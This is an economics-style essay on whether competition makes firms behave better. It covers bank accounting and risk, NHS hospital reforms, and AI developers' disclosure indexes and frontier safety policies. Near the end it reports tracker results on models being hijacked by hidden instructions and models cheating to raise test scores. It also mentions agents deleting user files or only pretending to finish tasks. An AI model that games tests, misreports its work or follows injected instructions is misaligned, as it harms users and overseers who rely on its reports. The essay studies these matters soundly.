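Both findings could be right. Jiang and colleagues measured how far a bank's accounts depart from normal practice, and their formula allows normal practice to change when a state lets in banks from other states. Without that allowance, they might have mistaken a better-fitting formula for greater honesty. But if competition led every bank in a state to recognise its losses six months late, the formula could treat much of the delay as normal. Their study is therefore better evidence that competition exposes unusual accounts than that it makes a whole industry more candid.

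### Safety: the same competition made banks riskier

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) applied almost the same measure of competition to 446 listed bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. It estimated that this volatility would rise by 48% if a bank moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition. Because the paper's formula uses logarithms, the exact rise it implies is about 62%.

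Average losses on a bank's worst trading days rose by a similar amount. Banks facing more competition also contributed more to risk across the financial system, which matters here because much of the resulting harm falls on people who are neither the bank's owners nor its customers.

Jiang and colleagues then examined why. More competition reduced banks' profits and their charter value, roughly what the right to stay in business is worth. A bank with less to lose has less reason to be careful, and the same is true of a developer that earns less from each customer. Banks also earned more of their income outside traditional lending and lent more to new customers, whom they knew less about.

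Economists have also argued that competition should make banks safer by lowering interest rates on loans, which attracts more cautious borrowers and gives all borrowers less reason to take risks. An earlier study of the same American reforms found that bad loans became less common after states let in banks from other states. An international comparison found more banking crises in countries that made it harder for new banks to enter, although the countries also differ in many other ways.

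The result also calls for caution because it depends on how Jiang and colleagues measured competition. They found no significant effect on risk when they used cruder measures, such as whether a state had opened its borders at all or how concentrated its banking industry was. They see this as a reason to compare banks within a state, since other changes in a state could affect both its banking laws and its banks. A sceptic could reply that the finding assumes distance is a good measure of how much competition a bank faces.

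However, Bushman and colleagues used an entirely different measure of competition and also found that it increased risk, both for individual banks and for the system, and that it was associated with looser lending standards. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) later published their own result, with the same conclusion, in a peer-reviewed journal. The evidence that competition made banks riskier is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more open.

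A bank's share price can become more volatile without the bank behaving recklessly. Investors may expect a takeover, which the open borders made possible, or the bank may have stopped smoothing its reported profits. In the second case, some of the extra risk measured in one paper would result from the better disclosure found in the other. But neither explanation accounts for the looser lending standards or the shift towards new customers, so at least part of the increase in volatility probably came from what banks did.

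Competition that shrinks banks' profits could lead them to publish more reliable accounts and also to take more risk, because unreliable accounts can hurt a bank sooner than risky loans do. Investors who distrust a bank's accounts can charge it more for its next loan. A risky loan, by contrast, may bring in extra income for years before the borrower defaults, and if enough borrowers default together, other banks and the public share the loss.

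### Hospitals that competed on price

Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for hospital care. Until 1991, local health authorities ran the hospitals. The government then made the authorities buyers of care and had hospitals compete for their contracts. Buyers and hospitals could negotiate over price and quality, but the buyers had very little information about quality.

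Propper, Burgess and Gossage studied this market from 1991 to 1999 in *Competition and quality* (2008). They measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, and quality by the share of patients who died after a heart attack. They could also use policy changes, because the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it afterwards.

More competition between hospitals cut waiting times but raised the death rate. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) reported in an earlier version of the study that the difference in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was largest around 1995, when competition was at its height. This timing makes it less likely that the difference only reflects the poorer health of people in cities, where hospitals are close together, because their health would not rise and fall with government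 policy. According to PA Business (2008), the effect on the death rate more than cancelled a 7% improvement from better medical technology.

Propper argues that buyers could see waiting lists but not the quality of care, so hospital managers shifted their effort from quality to shortening the lists. Sellers in the credence-goods experiment behaved similarly. The NHS buyers were also officials who had to keep to budgets and did not personally suffer from poor care.

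The main objection is to using heart attacks as the measure of quality. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital attracts few more of them by treating them better. If hospitals moved money from emergency care to planned operations, for which they did compete, the quality of planned care may have improved. Propper and colleagues accept that competition could therefore have raised quality overall. The reform would then look better, but the improvement would still have come from worse care for the patients with the least choice.

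### Hospitals that received a fixed price

In 2006 the NHS tried again with different rules. Family doctors had to offer each patient who needed planned care a choice of five hospitals. An online booking system showed the distance to each hospital and its waiting time. The government now set the price of each treatment, with adjustments for factors such as local wages and the severity of the illness, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. A hospital lost the payment for any patient who went elsewhere.

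*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. It measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. A lower index means more competition. For example, two hospitals with half the patients each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and four with a quarter each give 2,500.

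A good hospital may attract so many patients that its market looks concentrated, so quality can affect measured concentration as well as the reverse. To avoid this problem, Gaynor and colleagues calculated the concentration index in their main results from predicted rather than actual market shares. They predicted where patients would go from characteristics that a hospital's quality could not influence.

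The study found that a 10% lower index of market concentration was associated with 2.46% fewer deaths among heart-attack patients in hospital. At the average death rate of 13.2%, that is a reduction of a third of a percentage point, or roughly one fewer death a year in a hospital that admits 361 such patients annually. By the same formula, replacing two equal hospitals with four would halve the index and mean about 16% fewer deaths. Patients in more competitive areas also went home slightly sooner. Hospital spending and the share of patients waiting more than three months did not change measurably.

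Patients seem to have used their new freedom to choose a hospital. Hospitals that had low heart-attack death rates before the reform gained more planned patients afterwards than those with high rates, and their patients travelled further to reach them. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and values the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

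Heart-attack patients had no more choice of hospital in 2006 than in 1995, so the improvement must have reached them indirectly. Competition may have led to better management. The American Economic Association mentions a survey of English hospitals in which those with more competition tended to be better run, and a well-run hospital may be better at emergencies as well as planned operations. Price competition may have harmed heart-attack patients indirectly, if cuts in a hospital's costs affected every ward.

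A separate study of the reform, *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) by Cooper and colleagues, also found that heart-attack mortality fell where competition was stronger. Most American research on Medicare, which also pays hospitals fixed prices, has similar findings. But Gaynor and colleagues cite one study of the Los Angeles area that found higher mortality in more competitive markets, and another that found no effect.

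The English result in *Death by Market Power* is also less secure than the paper's title suggests. Without adjustment for changes in patients' age and health, staffing and the number of admissions, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The effects on deaths from all causes and on heart-attack deaths in or out of hospital were significant even without those adjustments.

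A commentary for the Health Foundation, a British charity, argues that both English studies overstated the benefit of competition. The studies relied on routine administrative records, which may not identify heart attacks reliably or show how ill each patient was. The second problem is real, since Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, note that the risk of death differs between types of heart attack. If the mix of types changed differently in cities and the countryside, death rates could change even if care did not.

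A fixed price does not guarantee better care, either. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Gravelle, Siciliani and Moscelli, 2020) found that after the same reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them, probably because the official price was too low.

Suppose a hospital receives £6,000 for each hip replacement. If the operation costs £5,500, each extra patient earns the hospital £500, so it is worth spending some money on better care to attract more patients. If the operation costs £6,500, each extra patient loses the hospital £500, so a reputation for good care adds to its losses. A hospital with rivals nearby can reduce those losses by lowering its quality so that some patients go elsewhere, but an isolated hospital can't, because its patients have no alternative.

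The 2006 reform is closer to a test of responsiveness than the models and experiments are. The government made the same demand of every hospital, and those with more rivals responded more, at least for heart attacks. But it attached money to the demand, and where the money was too little, hospitals with more rivals responded less. The result therefore provides little evidence of how competing hospitals would have reacted to a demand with no money attached.

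### Compliance when customers want the rule bent

In all these cases, the people a firm wanted to please also wanted good conduct, if they could recognise it. Investors want accurate accounts, and patients want to survive. But some rules protect the public from a firm's own customers, and competition may have a very different effect in those cases.

A hypothetical garage charges $30 to test a car's exhaust fumes and can expect another $200 in profit from repairs if the driver stays a customer. The driver of a dirty car wants it to pass, but other residents want it off the road. If the garage is the only one in town, it can fail the car and still keep the driver. If there are five garages and one is known to be lenient, failing the car could cost the garage $230.

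Passing the car illegally also risks a fine. If the fine is $10,000 and inspectors catch one false pass in a hundred, the expected cost is $100. A garage with no rivals still gains nothing by cheating, but a garage that would otherwise lose $230 is better off cheating. If inspectors catch one false pass in twenty, the expected cost is $500, and a garage is better off staying honest however many rivals it has. Competition can therefore lead an honest garage to cheat when enforcement is weak, but it only makes the tests cheaper when enforcement is strong.

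The problem in this example is that the garage is highly responsive to its customers. Similarly, a company that pays an agency to rate its debt may want a flattering rating, and a developer that pays an outside firm to test its model may want a short report with few objections. In each case, the people who rely on the result don't choose who produces it. More competition among testing firms could make them cheaper but also more lenient, unless someone other than the developer chose the tester or checked its work.

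Enforcement can also bring improvements that people often expect from competition. In the 1990s, NHS hospitals cut their waiting times where they faced more rivals. After 1997 the government discouraged competition, but from 2000 to 2005 it ran a major campaign against long waits, and they fell substantially. Hospitals that met targets for waiting times and finances could also earn more independence. Health spending and much else changed in those years, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a regulator who can measure an outcome may be able to improve it without adding rivals.

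### What decides the direction

The next table compares the main outcomes in the bank and hospital studies. "Buyers" means whoever supplied the money or chose the provider, including the investors who funded the banks.

| Outcome | Could buyers see it? | Who bore the harm of poor conduct? | How was the price set? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of bank accounts | Yes, partly by comparing banks | Mostly investors | By the market | Fewer unusual figures, but perhaps later recognition of losses |
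| Bank risk | Only in part | Investors, other banks and the public | By the market | Worse |
| Hospital waiting times in the 1990s | Yes | Patients | By negotiation | Better |
| Heart-attack deaths in the 1990s | Hardly at all | Patients, not the authorities that paid | By negotiation | Worse |
| Heart-attack deaths after 2006 | A little | Patients | By government | Better |
| Hip and knee replacements after 2006 | Partly | Patients | By government, probably too low | Worse |

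These results differ largely because buyers could see some outcomes better than others. Competition shortened waiting times and made unusual accounting less common, and both were fairly easy to compare. It increased bank risk and, in the 1990s, worsened heart-attack care, both of which were much harder to judge from outside.

But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because heart-attack care was not much easier to judge after 2006. The booking system showed waiting times, and the government website that listed hospitals' death rates did not start until 2007, the last year of the study by Gaynor and colleagues. Family doctors may still have known which hospitals were good. The fixed price may have mattered more, since a hospital that saved money by giving worse care could no longer use the savings to undercut its neighbours.

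These explanations are difficult to separate because the 2006 reform introduced patient choice, better information and fixed prices within a few years, and also let some hospitals keep their surpluses. Gaynor and colleagues could estimate the effect of the whole package in more and less competitive areas, but not the effect of each part. The hip and knee results at least support the view that the price matters, because patients had the same right to choose and hospitals with more rivals still did worse.

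The effect of competition also depends on who bears the harm. NHS patients and bank investors can act on what they learn, but families can lose their savings when a bank they never chose fails and brings down others.

### From banks and hospitals to AI developers

The AI market of late 2026 resembles the NHS of the 1990s more than the NHS after 2006, because developers set their own prices and buyers can judge prices much more easily than testing. A developer that saves money on testing can spend it on a price cut, a faster release or more chips, so the 1990s results suggest that competition between close rivals could make testing worse. Competition should help with faults that customers notice themselves, such as a coding assistant deleting their files, which are more like long hospital waiting lists.

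The small number of leading developers makes comparison harder. Jiang and colleagues could estimate normal provisions because they had 27,137 quarterly observations from hundreds of banks in much the same business. Two or three developers, each releasing a few models a year and testing them in its own way, provide too few comparable cases to establish what is normal. Transparency scores from outside organisations may help, but they can cover only what developers reveal.

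A bank also finds out within a year or two whether its provisions were adequate, because borrowers either repay or do not. A hospital knows within a month whether most of its heart-attack patients have survived. Many AI safeguards are meant to prevent rare events, so years without a disaster may mean that a safeguard works, that nobody has tried to get past it, or that the developer has been lucky. Customers and investors will find it much harder to learn from such results.

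Fast product cycles add to the problem. Restatements fell two years after the banking reform, and the main hospital study measured changes over four years. At the rate The Decoder counted, the top model on Epoch AI's index changes about a dozen times in two years. By the time outsiders learn how careless a developer was with one model, the developer may have replaced it several times. The developer's reputation can still carry over to its next model, as a hospital's does when its surgeons change, but only if outsiders have reason to think the developer still works the same way.

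Bank risk is the closest match for harm to third parties. Banks became riskier even though they had examiners, accounting rules and a securities regulator. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers in early 2026 managed most risks voluntarily. If competition encouraged banks to take more risk under closer supervision than this, expecting it to make AI developers more cautious would be optimistic.

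The effect might be weaker in AI. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the extra risk to lower profits and charter values, and American banking was an established industry when the barriers were removed. In a fast-growing market, a developer can gain a close rival and still expect larger profits than before, so it would have more to lose from a disaster. This incentive to avoid risk would weaken if growth slowed or if price cuts took most of the profit.

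The encouraging hospital results probably apply less well to AI than the worrying bank results do. NHS hospitals are public bodies, and the government both set their prices and paid for the care. Their staff may also have wanted to be known as the best for its own sake, which the American Economic Association mentions as a possible reason for the improvement. Safety researchers at AI companies may have similar motives, but they work alongside investors who want growth. No government sets the general price of AI models, and it would be hard to choose a sensible price for a product that changes every few weeks.

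A government could, however, stop developers from competing on testing, much as the NHS ended competition on price. If every developer had to complete the same tests before release, and an inspector checked, none could get ahead by skipping them. Developers would still compete on price and quality, as Askell and colleagues recommend. The hip and knee replacements show that a government that sets the wrong level can make competing firms avoid the work it wants them to do. A test that was too costly for the protection it gave might lead developers to design models around the test, or to leave out the uses it covered.

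## What AI developers disclose

American banks published more reliable accounts when they faced more rivals, partly because investors could compare one bank with another. No study seems to have tested whether the same is true of AI developers, but two groups now score what developers tell the public. Their scores suggest that rivalry encourages developers to publish results that help sell a model and to hide facts a rival could use. The scores do not show whether competition has made developers more or less open overall.

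### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products.) Of these indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, including training data, human labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, its risks and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. A company earns points for disclosure, whether or not its practices are good. For example, it can earn a point by stating the level of risk at which it would withhold a model, however high that level is.

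Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers and scored 13 for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage.

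The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells models to businesses, came second with 72. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 14. These scores were still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on them in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

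### Why the average fell

Competition may have contributed to the index's fall from 58 to 41, since frontier developers' leads over their rivals shrank sharply between 2023 and 2025. But the index also changed in three ways between 2024 and 2025, which could account for some of the fall.

First, the researchers scored different companies. The table shows the nine companies they scored in both years.

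| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | The company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | The company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | The company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | The company |
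| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | The researchers |
| Average of the nine | – | 55 | 49 | – |

The average for these nine companies fell by 6 points, about a third of the overall fall of 17. The rest came from changes in which companies the index covered. Five companies that had averaged more than 60 in 2024 left the index, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22, joined it.

Second, fewer companies wrote their own reports in 2025. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports, releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so much of that year's rise in scores came from companies completing the reports. In 2025 the reports written by companies scored an average of 54, and those written by the researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in openness, because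 the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators based on public information, such as terms of use. But a company that stops writing its own report can lose points without becoming more secretive.

Third, only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some became harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The new indicators and revisions also affect the score changes for individual companies in the table, so Meta's fall of 29 points does not mean that it withdrew 29 facts.

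Comparing companies scored on the same new indicators is more informative. Google and Meta both wrote their own reports in both years, but Google lost 6 points and Meta lost 29. Meta therefore probably became less open relative to Google, unless the new indicators suited Google better. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because Mistral stopped writing its own report and its flagship model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one.

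Some companies clearly withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Wan and colleagues link such losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. That is plausible, but a field can become more commercial without gaining competitors, and the growing number of lawsuits over training data may also have discouraged disclosure.

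The timing also does not fit the simple view that competition makes developers disclose less. In October 2023, when GPT-4 had one of the longest leads on record, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's founders, already thought that developers were becoming less transparent. His example in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was OpenAI, which had openly said it would not disclose some things. A long lead had evidently not made OpenAI forthcoming. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, so their average score rose over the whole period in which leads shortened.

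### Companies under different pressures

Comparing companies within one edition avoids the problem of indicators changing between editions. The 2025 edition scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. All five ranked in the middle, scoring from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

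If they are right, public comparison can discourage developers from ranking last without making them compete for first place. That would be a much weaker effect than unravelling, in which the best developer publishes first. But xAI competes with the same companies and scored 14, so fear of a low rank does not seem to motivate every developer. The Forum's members may also resemble one another because they are large. They scored worse than other companies on what went into their models and slightly better on what happens after release. Many of the points in the latter category are for written policies, which a company with a big legal department can easily produce.

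Anthropic and OpenAI, which are now almost level at the frontier, had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its terms for rewarding people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data. Close rivals may be copying each other's disclosures, but matching results are not enough to show it. Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88 indicators, and so did Midjourney and xAI, mostly because both disclosed so little. To show copying, researchers would need the date of each disclosure, to see whether one company published something soon after the other.

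The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. IBM advertises its models partly on this basis.

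There are reasons to be cautious about this difference. All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, but only two of the seven mixed companies did. Those two, Google and OpenAI, scored 41 and 35, close to the 39 scored by Amazon, a business supplier. The three highest scorers may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a leading developer probably has little to learn from how IBM trained it. One company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

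Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher than those that did not, but the gap falls to 4 points if IBM is excluded. The code appeared while the researchers were already collecting reports, so it had little time to affect the scores.

### What attracts customers and what helps rivals

The individual indicators give a better idea of what developers gain and lose by disclosing. The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each fact in 2025.

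| Fact | Companies that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks the company considered | 9 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing power used for the final training run | 2 |
| How far the training data overlap with the tests | 0 |

Almost every company publishes capability results, which help it compete for customers. Far fewer publish the results of risk tests, which Wan and colleagues point out could help someone sue the company. None reports how much its training data overlap with its test questions, although a model that has seen the questions may do much better on the test than in a customer's work. If only one developer published this overlap, its scores would look doubtful while its rivals' scores still looked good. Competition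 therefore gives developers a reason to publish impressive results, but not the information outsiders need to check them.

A made-up example shows how a close rival can affect these decisions. A developer could publish four facts about its new model. The figures are effects on its yearly profit, in millions of dollars.

| Fact | Gain from customers | Loss because rivals learn from it | Loss from lawsuits and bad press | Total |
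|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often hidden instructions in a document can hijack the model | 30 | 2 | 1 | +27 |
| How much computing power training took | 1 | 40 | 0 | −39 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 | 30 | 50 | −75 |
| How often the model helps people defraud strangers | 0 | 1 | 10 | −11 |

The developer publishes how easily an email could hijack its AI agent, but not how much computing power it used. A bank that wants an agent to read its customers' emails needs to know the hijacking risk and may choose another developer if it gets no answer. Rivals learn little from that result about how to build a better model. The bank has little use for the computing figure, but a rival could use it to estimate the cost of catching up.

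Suppose instead that the nearest rival is a year behind. The bank has no equally good alternative, so publishing the first fact might gain the developer only $5 million. The rival can also do less with the figure for computing power, so publishing it might lose the developer only $10 million. The developer still publishes the first fact and hides the second, but it has less reason to do either. A closer rival can therefore make a developer both more open to customers and more secretive about its methods, and an average over 100 indicators could hide both changes.

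A close rival makes much less difference to the other two decisions. Even with no rivals, the developer would lose at least $45 million by disclosing the sources of its training data, because of the lawsuits. Publishing the fraud result would bring in no customers and would hardly help rivals. The developer would not publish either fact even if it faced less competition.

Anthropic and Google have both cited competition as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic said that information on 27 indicators was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google said that the exact amount of computing power it used, combined with other facts, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also argued that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in that data.

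Protecting the public from attackers is a more attractive reason for secrecy than protecting profits, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters to a developer. But security does not seem to require complete secrecy, since Google and Anthropic both describe how they prevent theft of their models, in enough detail to earn the point for that disclosure. Neither explanation for secrecy about training data mentions copyright, although Wan and colleagues see lawsuits as one reason for it and note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one.

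### System cards

Developers usually publish the results of risk tests in a system card (some call it a model card or technical report), which also describes a new model's risks and safeguards. In 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs had tested their flagship model for risks before release and reported the results at release.

Developers have made some of these documents less informative or stopped publishing them. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, such as requests for help with terrorism or fraud. It published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how staff and automated systems detected misuse, and when OpenAI would warn, suspend or ban a user. Its card for a later model, o3, contained much less about enforcement.

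A late model card can be almost as unhelpful as a missing one. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed there for about seven weeks, so if its developer took six weeks to publish the card, most customers would have chosen a model before they could read it. A developer in a close race has a reason to release the model first and publish the card later, and customers who want the newest model immediately give it little reason to wait.

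Even a full card published on time leaves a lot out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public documents rarely give exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers that let outsiders test their models can also influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the testers may publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, so they want independent auditors to see those details and publish their conclusions. An auditor could check a claim about safeguards without showing rivals how to copy them.

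### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on safety as well as disclosure. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

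Information sharing is one of the six areas. The table compares the July grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall score, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
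| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D+ | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | C | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | C− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | D− |

Two companies improved at sharing information and six got worse. The three developers closest to the frontier now have much better grades than the others, which would fit a race to the top among close rivals. But Anthropic and OpenAI both slipped while competing closely, and only Google DeepMind moved up to join them. Small changes in these grades may mean little, since a new expert had joined the panel and the experts use their own weights.

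The information-sharing grade also covers more than disclosure. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A fully transparent company could still disagree with that statement.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe them. One of its experts also warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than others although the differences in the largest risks are marginal. Competition on safety grades could encourage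 this, because a better description of the same tests may earn a better grade.

Both indexes provide some direct evidence of responsiveness because they record what companies disclosed after being asked. The 2024 Transparency Index is the clearest case. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the Safety Index survey also produced new information when five companies answered it for the December 2025 edition. In its answers to the 2026 survey, OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only after broad use of the model inside the company. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others do better or worse.

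Companies can easily stop answering requests for information. Half as many companies wrote reports for the Transparency Index in 2025 as in 2024, and xAI answered earlier Safety Index surveys but not the 2026 one. Neither index shows that companies with closer rivals are more likely to reply.

### What rivalry encourages and what needs a rule

Customers can sometimes compare developers without the developers' cooperation. The safety company Gray Swan, for example, runs a public tracker with 17 tests of how models behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers could hijack Google's Gemini 4 Argon with hidden instructions 2.3% of the time, and an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

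Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. That seems realistic for these two faults, because customers have good reason to switch if an agent leaks their files or only pretends to finish a task. Developers will probably publish and improve such results when rivals are close, although each will prefer to advertise the tests it does best on.

The number of published safety policies does not by itself show why companies wrote them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025. Such a policy sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has certain capabilities. The companies may have been copying their rivals, but several had also promised governments that they would write a policy, and others were preparing for new laws.

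Competition gives leading developers little reason to reveal their training data, computing power or the harm their models do to people who aren't customers. IBM and Writer disclose their computing power voluntarily, but they have less to lose than a developer at the frontier. In the example, a developer that is the only one to publish its computing power loses $39 million a year. If a rule made all developers publish theirs at the same time, it would learn from its rivals too and could recover much of that loss. A common rule would do less to protect developers from copyright lawsuits, so they would probably still resist disclosing their training data, which the EU now requires them to summarise in public.

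## What AI developers do about safety when rivals are close

Several leading developers have published safety policies that let them take fewer precautions if their rivals do. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training or a release while their models were close competitors. Most of these delays followed problems with the companies' own models, and it is hard to find a case of one company delaying something because a rival had.

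### What the policies say about rivals

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a frontier safety policy. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group. They found that at least six developers judge the danger of their own models partly by comparing them with what else is available. The table shows when each developer adopted its rule and what the rule allowed in October 2025. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards.

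| Developer | Adopted | When the rule applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust its security against theft |
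| Meta | February 2025 | An attack would be possible without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Count only the extra help its model gives |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research or tools, perhaps including other models, already give similar help | Count only the extra help its model gives |
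| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer releases a model past a threshold without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards, on four conditions |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most detailed conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to another developer's actions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

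The last condition, that OpenAI remain more careful than its rival, could still allow it to weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 61% and still meet the condition, although 39 dangerous requests in 100 would get through instead of one. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

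Anthropic has moved further than the others. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency clause but kept a general promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its protections against chemical and biological weapons, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

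An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Suppose it needed four months to make the argument. It would have to wait if its lead were a year, but if a rival were seven weeks behind, it could go ahead before the work was half done.

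In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make the same strong argument. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions in that case, and to delay if necessary. This promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all of them provide it is 64% with two competitors but only 33% with five.

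The third situation is closer to a race to the top. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so. Anthropic would have more safeguards to copy if it had more competitors.

Anthropic later added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" such a pause. Outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

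By contrast, an older OpenAI promise treats a close rival as a reason to leave the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the company's charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would have to accept that the rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety, and it has strong commercial reasons not to.

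### How small risks add up

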